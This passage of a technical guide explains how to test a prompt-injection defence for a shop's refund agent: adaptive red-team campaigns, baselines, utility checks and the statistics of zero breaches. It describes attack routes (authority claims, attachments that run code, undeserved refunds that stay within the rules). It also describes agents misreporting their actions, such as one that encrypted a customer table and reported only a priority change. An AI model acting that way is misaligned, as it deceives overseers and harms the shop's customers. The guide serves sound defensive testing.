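Small variations like these can determine whether a defence stops an attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four enforcement layers against 33 attack variants that would work if nothing stopped them. A list of permitted tools let through 27, simple checks on the arguments 18, and hardened checks six. The strictest layer, which tied each call to the user's task, let through one.

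They then ran two small open models against fixed injections. Attacks succeeded about as often against the simple check as against the hardened one, at 10% and 9% on one model and 21% and 22% on the other. The fixed injections didn't vary the arguments, so testing through the model missed a threefold difference between the two checks.

The tester also needs two controls. First, a few permitted refunds should go through the same test software and appear in the ledger, since a layer with an expired payment key would reject every refund and get a perfect score. Second, the forbidden calls should succeed against a dummy payment service with the layer off, which shows that they are valid.

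Somebody who hasn't seen the layer's code should write a second set of calls. The first version of the rules in *Parallax* had gaps, such as unprotected password files. The developers found the gaps by testing, closed them and then reported results, apparently for the same cases. This is a sensible way to improve a layer, but it makes the result of 277 out of 280 a poor guide to how the layer would handle unfamiliar calls. The shop can also generate thousands of random calls and compare the layer's decision on each with the formula, which is practical because the rule is short.

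### Step two: attack the whole system

In the second step, attackers write tickets, order notes and attachments for the complete agent, to look for routes that the writer of the list of calls didn't think of. The agent runs on a copy of the shop with invented customers and a dummy payment service.

The attackers should be adaptive in both senses that He et al. distinguish. They should know how the defence works, and they should revise their text after each attempt. The shop therefore gives them the enforcement rules at the start and shows them the result of every attempt.

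Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, point out that rewording an injection can't test a design such as CaMeL, which resists injected text by construction. The same is true of the shop's formula, because no phrasing can change whether an account paid for an order. But the attackers may find a way around the layer. The software that opens attachments might run code, as Manus's decoding step did, or the agent might have a tool for store credit that nobody had thought of as a refund. The attackers' goal should therefore be to breach the claim by any route.

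#### The budget

The shop could plan 300 campaigns, each against a different scenario, with up to 250 attempts per campaign, about the number He et al. allowed per task. That makes at most 75,000 runs of the agent. Damianakis and Psounis made 305,400 runs in 96 processor-hours using an open model. At that rate, the shop's test would take about 24 processor-hours, though a commercial model could cost much more.

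The number of attempts means little unless the shop also names the attack it used. Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo and four earlier automated attacks the same number of agent runs. Against DataFilter, AutoDojo succeeded in 33.4% of cases and the best of the others in 5.7%. A shop that had tested with one of the earlier attacks would have greatly overestimated DataFilter's protection.

Attackers also differ in the range of techniques they use. Damianakis and Psounis compared several attackers on AgentDojo using a catalogue of 34 techniques. The most successful attacker broke 84% of scenarios, but its successful attacks used only 21 techniques, and more than 99% of those attacks included a claim to authority. The broadest version of AutoPI broke 43% of scenarios and used 31 techniques. The shop should use one attacker of each kind and, if it can afford them, some skilled people. Help Net Security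 advises customers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testers covered, because the number of successful attacks mostly reflects how much testing they did.

#### Judging by what changed

Before each attempt, software saves the state of the shop's systems, and afterwards it compares three kinds of record. The payment ledger shows how much money moved and where it went. The database shows any changes that could cause a bad refund later, such as a new account on an old order. Network logs show whether anything other than the enforcement layer contacted the payment service. If refunds go out overnight, the comparison has to wait until morning.

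The agent's own summary doesn't count as evidence. TrendAI's ticket agent reported only a new priority after encrypting the customer table, and an agent could also report a refund it never made.

The software that judges success must also be separate from the enforcement layer. Aljumaily and colleagues used a judge that examined the effects of each call without using any defence's output. If the shop's judge relied on the enforcement layer to look up which accounts belonged to an order, one faulty lookup would cause errors in both. The judge should instead use a copy of the orders saved before the test.

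Someone should still check a sample by hand. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, two of the researchers each labelled 200 attack episodes, and their labels matched the software's at least 96% of the time. The software missed some attacks because it looked for the attacker's exact wording in a falsified report. A sum of money is easier to check than a report, but a sample would reveal mistakes such as refunds recorded against the wrong attempt.

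The shop should also count the forbidden refunds that the model requested and the layer refused. Behind the strictest layer that Aljumaily and colleagues tested, the two models requested the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the attacker achieved the goal in only 1.3% and 7.7%. A shop with similar figures would know that it was relying almost entirely on the layer, so any gap in it would be serious.

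### Step three: run the attacks without the defence

If no attack succeeds in step two, the attacks may have been too weak to work even without the layer, as they were on the office tasks in the independent test of Progent. The shop therefore repeats the test with the layer off, still using the dummy payment service.

Suppose 120 of the 300 campaigns succeed without the layer and none succeed with it. The layer clearly made a difference. Now suppose only two succeed without it. If the true success rate is 2 in 300, a layer that did nothing at all would still produce a clean result with probability

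(1 − 2/300)^300 ≈ 0.13

A clean result would then be weak evidence for the layer.

The tester should first replay the texts from step two against the undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues suspected that their attack on Progent was less persuasive to the model because it was written to get past a defence. If so, the replay may underestimate how vulnerable the undefended agent is. Running new campaigns against that agent would correct for this.

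A tester can instead start with injections that work on an undefended agent and replay them against the defences, which takes less effort but gives less information. Damianakis and Psounis did this with 351 injections, replaying each one once against three system-level defences. Of these, 7.7% still worked against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. They treat these rates as lower bounds because nobody had revised the injections to get past these defences.

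If almost no attacks work against the undefended agent, the tester should check whether the agent can perform the attacker's task at all. An employee can test this by asking it directly to make the forbidden refund. Damianakis and Psounis ran an equivalent check up to 50 times per scenario, which gave them an upper limit on how many scenarios any attacker could be expected to break. When Narisetty and colleagues directly asked their agent to carry out the six attacker goals in the office setting, it could achieve only three.

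If the agent can make the refund but ignores the injections, the model itself may be resisting them. The shop can then test the layer by substituting a more obedient model or simulating a hijack. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which smaller agents read data for a main program. To simulate a hijack, the testers deleted a smaller agent's real task whenever its data contained an injection, and gave it only the data with the attacker's text. In tests with Claude Opus 4.7, 310 of 735 injections succeeded without the system's policies and none succeeded with them.

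The shop also needs a run with neither the layer nor an attack, because agents make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the smaller model did something unauthorised in 40% of the attack-free episodes when it had no defence. Without this run, a tester could blame attackers for the agent's own errors.

### Step four: measure utility and wrongful refusals

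The shop takes a set of past tickets, removes the personal details, and has an experienced employee record the correct outcome for each. The agent then handles the tickets with and without the layer. The shop should add injections to some of the tickets and measure utility separately on clean and injected ones, as He et al. do. An agent that abandons any ticket containing a suspicious sentence would do well on the clean tickets but badly on the injected ones.

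A wrongful refusal is a refund that the formula permits but the layer blocks. Since the rule is exact, each of these is a bug, such as a mismatch after the bank replaces a customer's card. The layer will also refuse some honest customers by design. One may have closed the account they paid from, and another may deserve more than the price of the kettle because it ruined a worktop. Staff must handle these cases with a separate tool that the agent can't call, so the shop should count them to see how much work the agent saves.

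Stricter layers often refuse more legitimate work. In *Parallax*, a stricter configuration blocked all 280 harmful calls but also refused 18 of 50 legitimate ones. The default refused none of the 50, although its true refusal rate could still be nearly 6%. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, the policies reduced tasks completed under attack from 523 to 351 out of 735.

The shop should decide before testing how large a drop in task completion it will accept. Aljumaily and colleagues set a margin of 10 percentage points, and a defence passed only if the whole confidence interval for the drop stayed within it. On the smaller model, combining the strictest layer with prompt markings and a detector reduced completion by an average of six points, but the combination failed because the interval extended to a drop of 21 points. They had planned 104 attack-free episodes per defence but ran 78, which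 made the intervals wider.

A ten-point drop in accuracy would be large for the shop, since one more customer in ten would have a problem. If the agent gets about 95% of tickets right, measuring a difference between versions to within three points takes roughly 400 tickets for each version, and measuring it to within five points takes about 150.

### Step five: repeat after every change

A result applies to the version the shop tested. A new model, prompt, tool or permission can make it out of date, as the extra permission did for Hardy's compiler. The shop should apply ETSI's advice on retesting to all four kinds of change, however small.

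The effect of a defence can depend on the model. Aljumaily and colleagues added the same protective prompt to both of their models. The rate at which the larger model obeyed injections fell from 86% to 55%, while the smaller model's rate fell only from 67% to 65%. A newer model may also be worse in some respects. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. Employees who paste customers' emails into the refund agent would be exposed to this weakness.

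Step one needs no model and runs quickly, so the shop can repeat it after every software change. If the change adds a tool or permission, the tester must first add the newly possible calls to step one. If the model or prompt changes, the shop must repeat steps two to four. The shop should keep its old attacks but also commission new ones, because a fix may stop one attack but not similar ones.

### How much zero successes prove

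If n trials are independent and each has probability p of a breach, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is 1.0% with 300 clean trials and 0.48% with 629, the number of security cases in AgentDojo.

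| Clean trials | Upper bound on the breach rate | Chance of a breach in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 1.9% | 85% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 629 | 0.48% | 38% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column shows why a bound of 1% may not reassure the shop. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be high enough that an attacker with 100 attempts would probably succeed, though it could also be far lower or even zero. To rule out more than a 5% chance of success for that attacker, the shop would need almost 6,000 clean trials.

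#### Reworded copies

The formula fails if the trials depend on one another. Suppose a tester takes ten attack strategies and writes 30 versions of each. Since a model's responses to different versions of one strategy tend to be similar, the 300 tickets provide much less information than 300 unrelated attacks. In the extreme case, where all versions of a strategy succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

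Survey statisticians use a correction for partial dependence. If each strategy has m versions and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 versions and a correlation of 0.1, 300 tickets are equivalent to about 77 independent trials, and the bound is 3.8%. If the correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 19, and the bound rises to 14%. A run with no successes gives no information about the correlation, but the run without the layer can give a rough estimate because it shows whether successes cluster in a few strategies.

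Clustering by task has the same effect. Behind the strictest layer, attacks on the larger model that Aljumaily and colleagues tested succeeded in 7.7% of 156 episodes. All 12 successes came from one of the 13 tasks, on which every attack succeeded. Treating the episodes as independent gives a confidence interval of 4% to 13%, which widened to between 0% and 23% when the researchers allowed for the clustering. With ten attempts per task, the chance of at least one success would also stay at about 8%, rather than rising to 55% as it would if the attempts were independent.

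For this reason, the shop should count its 300 campaigns as the trials, not the 75,000 attempts, most of which are revisions of earlier ones. Dividing 3 by 75,000 would give a meaningless bound of 0.004%, because the attempts aren't independent. The campaigns are independent only if the tester draws scenarios and strategies separately for each one. The 1% bound then applies to how often this attacker, with up to 250 attempts, would beat a scenario of this kind, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

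Repeating the test until it passes also invalidates the bound. An agent with a true breach rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean result in 300 trials. If the shop changes a few words in the prompt after each failure and retests until it gets a clean result, it has a 22% chance of getting one within five rounds, even if the changes have no effect. The shop should therefore record every round, including the failures.

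### Refunds that obey the rules

An agent could pass every step and still give away money without breaching the claim. A planted passage might lead it to treat an undamaged kettle as cracked on arrival and refund £40 to the card used to buy it. The agent might also refund another customer's order to that customer's card.

Aljumaily and colleagues found that the same kind of attack still got through in a simulation. With the strictest layer, a fully hijacked model still achieved some attacker goal in 23.1% of episodes, though none of the actions was among the most severe. The remaining attacks put false or harmful content into reports and emails that the agent had permission to write. More checks on the arguments can't prevent this, because the arguments are valid.

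The layer does limit what an attacker can gain. Someone who gets an undeserved refund gets their own money back and keeps the goods, so the shop loses at most what that customer paid. A daily limit on refunds would cap the total, and staff could inspect a random sample of refunded items. To measure the problem, the shop would have to rerun step two with a different goal and have an employee judge whether each refund was deserved.

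| Claim | Evidence | Pass condition | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer refuses every forbidden refund | Calls sent directly to the layer, including a second set by someone who hasn't seen its code | No forbidden refund in the ledger, and every permitted control refund arrives | Kinds of call that nobody listed |
| No text gets around the layer | 300 adaptive campaigns of up to 250 attempts, judged from the ledger, database and network logs | No breaches | Stronger attackers, new techniques and breach rates below about 1% |
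| The layer accounts for the clean result | The same attacks, and new campaigns, with the layer off | At least 30 of the 300 new campaigns succeed | How the layer would handle attacks that the model already resists |
| Honest customers still get their refunds | 400 past tickets, with and without the layer | A loss of no more than three points across the whole interval, and no wrongful refusals | Rare kinds of ticket, and the decisions that staff make |
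| The result still applies | New rounds after changes to the model, prompt, tools or permissions | Every condition met again, with all rounds on record | Changes that a supplier makes without telling the shop |
| The agent pays only deserved refunds | None from this plan | None | Undeserved refunds within the rules, such as £40 for an undamaged kettle |
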